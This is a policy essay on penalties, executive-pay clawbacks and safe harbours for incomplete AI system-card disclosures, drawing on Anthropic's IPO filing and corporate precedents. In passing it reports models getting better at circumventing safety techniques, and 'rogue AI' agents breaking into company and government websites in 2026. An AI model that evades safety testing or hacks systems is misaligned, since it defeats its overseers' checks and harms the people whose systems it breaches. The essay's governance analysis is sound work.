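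Much of this gap is probably lawful, because companies have to disclose what matters to a reasonable investor, and many harms to other people never cost the company anything. But because of the gap, a clawback triggered by corrections to these filings would rarely take effect.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that listed companies report material AI incidents within four business days, as they must for cyberattacks, and describe their management of AI risk every year. One obstacle was that OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when it was written, but Anthropic has since listed. The proposal would give enforcers a dated statement to compare with a system card, though it would not require anyone to return pay. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the SEC has declined to write disclosure rules specific to AI.

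### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Its clawback policy lets it recover pay after a financial restatement, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Nasdaq requires every company it lists to have a clawback policy at least this strict.

Even after a restatement, the policy might recover very little. Chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 pay of $17.96 million consisted of salary, stock options and shares that he earns by staying at the company, and benefits such as personal security. The share awards also depended on the listing going ahead, but that is not a financial measure. None of the pay that Financial Express describes seems to depend on revenue or profit, so there would be no excess to recover under Rule 10D-1.

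Section 304 would cover much more if anyone's misconduct caused the restatement, because it includes all share-based pay. In February 2026 Anthropic awarded Amodei 2,374,010 shares, to be delivered in instalments and worth about $42 million at the price the company used for options that month. Any instalments he received in the year after Anthropic published faulty accounts would be at risk.

An executive whose pay does not depend on this year's profit has less reason to inflate it, but the mandatory clawback can then recover almost none of that pay.

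The prospectus is unusually frank about the limits of safety testing. Anthropic warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result", as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports. It also tells investors that:

- it cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*)
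- it may discover some capabilities only after it has released a model (The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026))
- new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them in time (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

These warnings help investors and protect Anthropic, because an investor who loses money when a dangerous capability comes to light will struggle to argue that the company promised its tests would catch everything. But a general warning is not a substitute for disclosing a specific result, and a company can mislead investors by describing a problem as possible when it has already happened.

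Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers the risks to everyone else only briefly, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. thezvi complains instead that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Both complaints are fair, but the law requires a prospectus to inform investors. The closest thing to Chakravorti's second prospectus is the system card, and no executive's pay depends on whether the system card is complete.

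### What clawbacks did to company accounts

Many American companies adopted clawback policies before the SEC required them, which let researchers study the effects. *The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior* (Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu, 2012) compared changes at companies that had adopted a policy with changes at similar companies that had not. Adopters went on to restate their accounts less often. Auditors charged them lower fees, and investors responded more strongly to their reported profits, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

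In 2015 the same four researchers published a less encouraging result. Executives can inflate profit in the books, for example by underestimating how many customers will fail to pay, or by changing the business, for example by cutting research that would have paid off later. Adopters inflated profit less through the books and more through changes to the business, and the total did not fall. Their profits and share prices improved at first, but the effect reversed after about three years. Cutting research can hurt a company more than an optimistic estimate does, and it never leads to a restatement.

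Clawbacks may reduce restatements without reducing errors. Pyzoha (2015) ran an experiment in which financial executives responded to an auditor's proposed restatement. With a clawback in force, executives with more incentive pay at stake were less likely to agree to the restatement, although a stronger auditor reduced this effect.

All this evidence has limits. Companies that chose a clawback may already have been improving their accounts, and matching them with similar companies only partly solves that problem. Rule 10D-1 also applies to companies that would never have volunteered. Still, the findings suggest that executives subject to a safety clawback could avoid omissions by running fewer tests, as they avoided accounting errors by cutting research, and could resist correcting a system card when the correction would cost them money.

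### Taking back pay when the accounts were right

Some companies have taken back pay without a restatement. Employees at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016, a week after a hostile Senate hearing, chief executive John Stumpf gave up $41 million of shares he had not yet received. The following April, after an investigation for the board, the bank took back another $28 million that it had already paid him. It also recovered or cancelled about $67 million of pay for Carrie Tolstedt, who had run its branches. These sums were far larger than most clawbacks, but the board acted only after the scandal became public.

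British bank regulators give boards less discretion. They required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses awarded from January 2015 for at least seven years if there was reasonable evidence that the employee had misbehaved or made a material error, or if the bank or the employee's business unit suffered a serious failure of risk management.

The closest precedent for penalizing an incomplete disclosure involves the British bank Barclays. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, found that former chief executive Jes Staley had recklessly approved a letter that misled the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays then announced that he would lose £17.8 million of bonuses and share awards. This was easy to do because the bank had not yet paid him most of that money.

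The aircraft maker Boeing lets its board recover incentive pay from an executive who broke a rule in a way that compromised a product's safety, or who negligently supervised someone who did. In 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, Boeing also made safety and quality worth 60% of the score that sets annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft division. But the power to recover pay matters only if the board uses it. When Dennis Muilenburg left as chief executive after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, he forfeited about $14.6 million in shares and kept about $62 million in shares and pension benefits.

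### Terms for a safety clawback

A developer could add a safety trigger to its existing policy, or a legislature could require one. The table compares Rule 10D-1 with one possible safety trigger.

| Term | Rule 10D-1 | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A restatement of the accounts | A finding that a system card left out a material result the developer held |
| People covered | All executive officers | Executives who approved the release or the card |
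| Period | Three financial years before the restatement | From release until correction, up to three years |
| Who decides | The board, with almost no discretion | Outside directors, after an independent finding |
| Amount | The excess over correct pay | A fixed share of bonuses and share awards for the period |
| Exceptions | Mainly where recovery costs more than it brings in | Omissions the company finds and promptly corrects itself |
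| Insurance | The company may not pay for it | The same |

The trigger is the hardest term of a clawback to write. Accounting has detailed standards and outside auditors who can insist on a restatement, but SB 53 provides no equivalent for system cards. If the developer's own correction triggered the clawback, executives would have the same reason to resist making one as those in Pyzoha's experiment. Using a finding by a regulator, a court or an auditor like the one Illinois will require as the trigger avoids that problem. Limiting the trigger to omitted results that the developer already had would excuse problems it honestly didn't know about, but a promised test that was never run should also count as an omission.

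Clawbacks should not apply to the evaluators who ran the tests. They are usually the first to know that a result is missing from the disclosure, and the threat of losing pay would discourage them from reporting it. An executive who objected to the omission in writing should also keep their pay.

**The amount to take back** has to be calculated in a new way, because a company cannot tell from a missing pathogen result what a bonus should have been. A company could copy Boeing and make safety part of the bonus formula, then recalculate the bonus once the missing result is known. If a model's safety score decided 20% of a $10 million bonus, an executive could lose at most $2 million. But this would give executives a reason to prefer tests that produce good scores. Taking back a fixed percentage of the bonus is cruder but distorts the tests less.

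Suppose an executive receives $4 million of share awards a year, and the policy puts 25% of them at risk. The developer releases a model in March 2028 without disclosing a required result, and an auditor reports the omission 18 months later. The executive would lose $1.5 million of the $6 million awarded over that period, which is more than the largest fine the company could owe California for a single violation. Directors could take back the full $6 million if the executive had known about the omission.

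Losing $1.5 million would matter much less to a founder. In 2026, Anthropic paid antitrust filing fees of $2.5 million each for Dario and Daniela Amodei, an amount the US charges only for holdings worth more than $5 billion. Control may matter more to founders than pay. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A pay clawback would not affect those votes.

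The decision to take back pay should not rest with people who report to the executive concerned. Anthropic is better placed than most companies because a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will choose most of its directors. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs the committee that sets executive pay, according to Financial Express. He also sits on the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), so the same director would hear about both an omitted disclosure and the executive's pay. However, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as thezvi points out. Outside directors will also receive $325,000 of shares a year, so they too lose money if bad news lowers the share price.

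Recovering executive pay may be difficult in California, where most of the large American developers are based. State law generally bars employers from taking back wages they have already paid. A federal rule can override this law, but a company's voluntary policy cannot. Developers could avoid this problem, and the risk that executives spend the money first, by holding back part of each share award for three years and cancelling it if an omission comes to light. Barclays and Wells Fargo recovered much of their money this way.

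## Comparing the designs: fault, detection and the size of the penalty

A developer could pay nothing for a missing test result under one law and hundreds of millions of dollars for the same omission under another. The table compares the designs on the features that cause this difference.

| Design | Trigger | Fault the enforcer must prove | What sets the payment | Who finds the gap | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
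| Cruise: driving permits | Misrepresented safety information | None | No payment, but the company cannot operate | Another agency told the DMV | None |
| Cruise: crash reports | Dragging left out | None | Days or violations | Officials who had the recording | $7,500 a day in the state case |
| Cruise: criminal charge | False record in a federal investigation | Intent | Deal with prosecutors | Officials who had the recording | $500,000 in the deal |
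| Cruise: investors' suit | Misleading public statement | Knowledge or recklessness | Investors' losses | Investors, using regulators' records | None |
| California (SB 53) | Missing document, false statement or broken framework | None, but good faith excuses a false statement | Severity | Outsiders comparing public documents | $1 million per violation |
| New York and Illinois | As in California | As in California | Severity | Employees, and in Illinois a yearly auditor | $1 million, then $3 million |
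| FRONTIER bill | Missing result or false statement | None for a missing result, knowledge for a false statement | Days | Yearly auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | $1 million a day |
| EU AI Act, models | Breach of the Act or bad information | Intent or negligence | Gravity and duration | AI Office, through requests and tests | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU merger filings | Misleading information | Intent or negligence | Gravity and duration | Third parties, or the company's later conduct | 1% of turnover |
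| Defective pricing | Undisclosed cost data | None | Overcharge, doubled for knowledge | Auditors | Twice the overcharge, plus interest |
| UK insurance | Undisclosed fact | None | Shortfall in the premium | Insurer investigating a claim | Whole claim, and the premium if deliberate |
| False Claims Act | False claim for federal money | Knowledge or recklessness | Three times the loss, plus a penalty per claim | Whistleblowers | None |
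| Consumer protection (Pieces, FTC) | Misleading or unsupported claim | None | Mostly orders to disclose or substantiate | Regulators | $10,000 per violation in Texas |
| GSA clause | Breach that the seller fails to fix | None | Cost of removing the system | Government tests and sellers' notices | 25% of the order |
| Nuclear filings | Incomplete or inaccurate filing | None, but intent raises the level | Severity level | A citizens' group, at North Anna | $372,240 per violation per day |
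| Engine certificates | Software missing from the application | None | Engines sold | Surprise tests | $25,000 per vehicle, before inflation |
| Section 304 | Restated accounts | Misconduct by anyone at the company | A year's incentive pay and share profits | Auditors and the SEC | That pay |
| Rule 10D-1 | Restated accounts | None | Pay above what correct figures would give | The company and its auditors | Three years' excess |

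Twelve of the eighteen designs allow at least some penalty without proof of fault. In the older designs, fault mostly determines how much a company pays. A contractor that knew its data were defective owes double, and Volkswagen paid more than four times as much per vehicle as Cummins. Under the FRONTIER bill, by contrast, an accidental omission could cost 90 times as much as a lie.

Under the older commercial rules, the penalty grows with the money at stake, such as the size of an overcharge or the value of an insurance claim or a fleet of trucks. The state AI laws cap the penalty at a fixed dollar amount, so a developer with $50 billion in revenue faces the same cap as one with $600 million.

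The largest payments came where somebody could check the company's account against evidence the company did not control, such as a truck's exhaust on the road. Regulators also investigate more closely where more money is involved, so the table does not establish that checking led to the larger payments. Still, the state AI laws look weak on this point, because most outsiders can compare a system card only with other documents that the same developer wrote.

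The designs also differ greatly in how they treat a company that never looked for the problem. Defective pricing covers only data that already existed. The UK's insurance law covers whatever a reasonable search would have revealed, and VEPCO paid a penalty over a geological fault that its managers had failed to learn about.

### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Customers cannot tell whether a silent company has tested, so companies publish good results and hide bad ones when disclosure is voluntary. Mandatory disclosure forces them to publish both, which makes testing less valuable to them, so fewer companies test.

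Suppose half of all products of some type are safe, and a test costs $6 million. Proof of safety would add $20 million to the maker's profit, and proof of danger would cut it by $10 million. If the maker must publish the result either way, the test is worth $5 million on average, so the maker skips it. If the maker can hide a bad result, customers become a little suspicious of every company that publishes nothing, which costs each of those companies, say, $2 million. Publishing a good result then leaves the maker $22 million better off than staying silent, and it can hide a bad result at no further loss. The test is now worth $11 million on average, so the maker runs it.

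Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure produces more testing, but customers never see the bad results.

Their model fits some AI tests better than others. In it, customers suffer the harm, so good test results increase sales. A company buying a document assistant will pay more for one that resists hidden instructions. But few subscribers will pay more for an AI model that cannot help make a pathogen, since the victims would mostly be strangers. So for catastrophic risks, the market gives a developer little reason to test under either disclosure rule, and most of the incentive has to come from the law.

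Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied companies that must pay for the harm they cause. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) summarise his results in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. Under strict liability, a company learns as much about its risks as society would want, because it pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the risk and can save money by preventing it. Under negligence, the outcome depends on whether courts ask only if the company took enough care, or also if it should have found out more.

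In Shavell's model, companies pay for actual injuries. A penalty for an incomplete system card has the same effect as strict liability only if it outweighs what the company saves by not testing.

Insurance can weaken that effect. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company may prefer to stay ignorant and insured, because a test could reveal that it is expensive to insure. The ban on companies insuring executives against clawbacks prevents this problem for executive pay. A law on system cards would need a similar ban on insurance against fines.

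### The price of skipping a test

Suppose a test of whether a model gives help with dangerous pathogens costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of finding a fault. Fixing the fault would delay the release at a cost of $200 million. Testing therefore costs $5 million plus a tenth of $200 million, or $25 million on average.

Now suppose the developer skips the test and the law imposes a strict penalty whenever somebody later finds an undisclosed fault. The fault exists one time in ten, and outsiders find half of such faults, so the developer pays the penalty 5% of the time. To make testing the cheaper choice, the penalty has to satisfy:

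penalty × 0.10 × 0.50 > $25 million

It must exceed $500 million.

If a rule punishes only known omissions, no penalty is large enough to make a developer run the test. A developer that skips the test can't be penalized, because it doesn't know about the fault, so skipping saves $25 million on average whatever the size of the penalty. A penalty above $400 million would still stop a developer that had already found the fault from hiding it, because a 50% chance of paying would cost more than the delay.

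A White House order of October 2026 has the same weakness. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that the order told the leading companies to disclose immediately any "rogue AI" incidents they knew of. Anthropic had apparently discovered its latest ones by searching old logs, months after they happened. A company that had never searched its logs would have had no such incidents to disclose.

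The next table applies several actual penalties to the example, assuming that the undisclosed fault would count as a single violation under each law and, for the EU, that the Commission could show negligence. The EU figures are for a company with $50 billion in turnover.

| Penalty | Amount if somebody finds the fault | Average cost of skipping the test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, maximum | $1 million | $50,000 |
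| SB 53 before legislators cut the cap | $10 million | $500,000 |
| FRONTIER bill, 90 days | $90 million | $4.5 million |
| EU, at General Electric's fraction of the maximum | $70 million | $3.5 million |
| EU, at Facebook's fraction of the maximum | $660 million | $33 million |
| EU, maximum | $1.5 billion | $75 million |

California's cap is 500 times too small. The European maximum is high enough, but only if the Commission fines an AI developer more like it fined Facebook than like it fined General Electric.

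The example's numbers are invented, and the true cost of delay could be much higher. Anthropic earned about $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, although it would keep selling its older models while it repaired a new one. But developers also have reasons to test that don't come from statutes. They fear lawsuits, lost customers and disasters, and several published system cards before any law required them. In the example, California's fine adds little to those reasons.

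The penalty can be smaller when detection is more likely. A strict penalty of about $278 million would be enough if outsiders found 90% of faults, but it would have to be $2.5 billion if they found 10%.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes raising that chance by giving independent auditors access to developers' internal records. They note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. They define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

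Auditors who only read records will miss a fault that nobody looked for, because finding one requires testing the model. In September 2026, US senators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test models, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which said the bill was unlikely to become law.

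### Named tests and fines that grow with revenue

A law could instead name the tests that every large developer must run and penalise any that are missing. Anyone with the list can see that a test is absent, whether or not the model has the fault. If every missing test were penalised, the penalty in the example would need to exceed only $25 million, a twentieth of the strict penalty for undisclosed faults.

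SB 53 does something similar when a developer promises a test in its own framework. But the fine for breaking that promise is at most $1 million for one violation, while the test costs $5 million. Skipping the test therefore saves the developer at least $4 million, not counting the risk of delay.

Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would have no drawback if the government could perfectly control how much companies tested, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. They point out that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to run a 30-minute flame test but not to test for toxic smoke. A list of required AI tests would have similar gaps and would go out of date faster.

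A developer could also run a named test badly. Suppose a weak version costs $1 million and catches the fault one time in five. It would cost $5 million on average, including delays, and save the developer $20 million. A named test therefore needs a minimum standard or an outside tester. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has picked.

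Scaling fines to revenue solves a different part of the problem, because a percentage cap rises as the company grows. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, a $500 million penalty is 1%. Scaling works less well for smaller companies, because a test costs them as much as it costs larger ones. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the same delay would cost only $2 million. Testing would cost it $5.2 million on average, so the strict penalty for an undisclosed fault would have to exceed $104 million, or 21% of its revenue. A penalty for skipping a named test would have to exceed only $5.2 million, about 1%.

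A sensible design would therefore name a short list of tests, fine developers a percentage of revenue for skipping them, and reserve a much larger penalty for hiding a result.

### Safe harbours

All these calculations assume that somebody else has to find the gap. A *safe harbour* gives the developer a reason to report it by reducing the penalty. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the reduction should be. A company that faces a $600 million penalty and a 50% chance of discovery expects to lose $300 million by staying silent, so it will report if the penalty for reporting is no more than that. Setting the reduced penalty at $300 million, or slightly less, leaves the company with almost the same reason to obey the law and saves the state the cost of investigating those who come forward.

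Few existing rules come close to this. Under the False Claims Act, prompt reporting can reduce triple damages to double. If those were the only costs, a violator would save money by reporting only when the chance of discovery exceeded two-thirds. SB 53 guarantees no discount for reporting.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that people know what they have done. A developer that skipped a test does not know whether its model has a fault, so a safe harbour also has to give the developer a reason to find out. The next table returns to the pathogen example with a strict penalty of $600 million and excludes the cost of repairing a model already on sale.

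| What the developer does | No discount for reporting | Full pardon | Reporter pays $225 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release and fixes any fault | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Releases first, tests later and reports any fault | $65 million | $5 million | $27.5 million |
| Never tests | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |

With no discount for confessing, a developer that skipped the test is better off never running it. With a full pardon, its cheapest plan is to release the model, test it afterwards and confess, which exposes the public to an untested model in the meantime. Only the partial discount makes testing before release the best choice for the developer, and testing late and confessing better than never testing. Regulators could not set the discount this precisely in practice, because they would not know the odds or the costs. But a developer that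 reports itself should still pay something close to what it gained by releasing early.

American environmental regulators have used a version of this since 1995. Under the EPA's audit policy, a company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can escape the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still collect any money the company saved by breaking the rule, so that companies don't profit from polluting and disclosing it later. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in 2011 that companies that disclosed violations and committed to police themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. That is encouraging, but the companies chose to come forward, and some of them may have improved anyway.

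The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues propose would protect auditors and researchers who test AI systems in good faith, provided that they follow established good practice and that the protection leaves no gap in liability. Developers would get no discount, but more people could look for faults without fear of a lawsuit. This would raise the chance of discovery and so lower the penalty needed for deterrence.

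### The objections to strict rules

After AI agents broke into companies and government websites in the summer of 2026, strict liability became popular in Washington. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* lists Nvidia's chief executive, a White House adviser and a former chair of the FTC among those who agreed that AI companies are liable for what their systems do. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that developers should meet the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make companies civilly and criminally liable when their agents hack somebody (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

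That debate is about paying for harm, but most of the objections also apply to penalties for incomplete disclosures.

Under strict liability, a developer might run the best test available, miss a fault and owe a large penalty when a better test later finds it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

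DT Next's *Product liability*, a reprinted editorial, makes the opposite case with the traditional example of a tiger. If the animal bites a neighbour, the owner pays, however carefully they guarded it. The analogy fits liability for harm better than penalties for incomplete disclosure, because a tiger's owner knows the animal is dangerous, while a developer may honestly not know what its model can do.

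The objection is therefore fair, but the law can meet it without going back to a knowledge rule. Suppose the pathogen test catches only 80% of faults. Under a purely strict rule, the penalty would have to exceed $525 million to make testing worthwhile, and a careful developer would still sometimes owe it. If the law excused developers that had properly run the required test and reported the result, $420 million would be enough, because testing would then also protect the developer when it missed a fault. California's good-faith exception does not depend directly on whether the developer ran any particular test. Tying the excuse to the test would give developers a better reason to look for faults.

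In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) predict countless court fights over AI, with a "historic paper trail" for lawyers to use. Companies may respond by writing less, and less candidly. At the hearing where Hawley called for liability, Chris Painter of METR asked for more public information about models' abilities, safeguards and incidents. A strict penalty on every sentence would discourage companies from volunteering that information.

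But a knowledge rule gives staff an even stronger reason not to write things down, because a memo about a bad result is evidence of knowledge, which the enforcer doesn't need to prove under a strict rule. A vague duty is the greater danger. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, studies incident reporting in fields such as medicine and transport. It warns that broad or ambiguous requirements can discourage reports or leave regulators with too many poor ones, and recommends mandatory reports for a narrow class of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. For system cards, that would mean strict penalties only for a short list of test results, with a gentler standard for anything a developer adds voluntarily.

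**The burden on small and open developers.** The state laws already exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from fines over system cards. Penalties are harder to design for developers that publish their models for anyone to download. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model, runs it on a cloud provider's computers and harms another company. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online essay, argues that whoever deploys the model should remain liable. But if only deployers were liable, a company could avoid liability for its riskiest model by publishing it.

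Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, rejects any special exemption for open models. He compares it to the discredited idea that charities should not have to pay for the harm they do. He argues that giving something valuable to the public does not remove the duty to take care. His argument supports a negligence standard more clearly than strict liability.

Responsibility is easier to divide for disclosures than for harm. Whoever published the system card can answer for what it left out, and a company that modifies the model can answer for its own claims about the new version. The developer of an open model can correct its card later, but it cannot recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more important for open models, and a public body could run the named tests for developers that cannot afford them.
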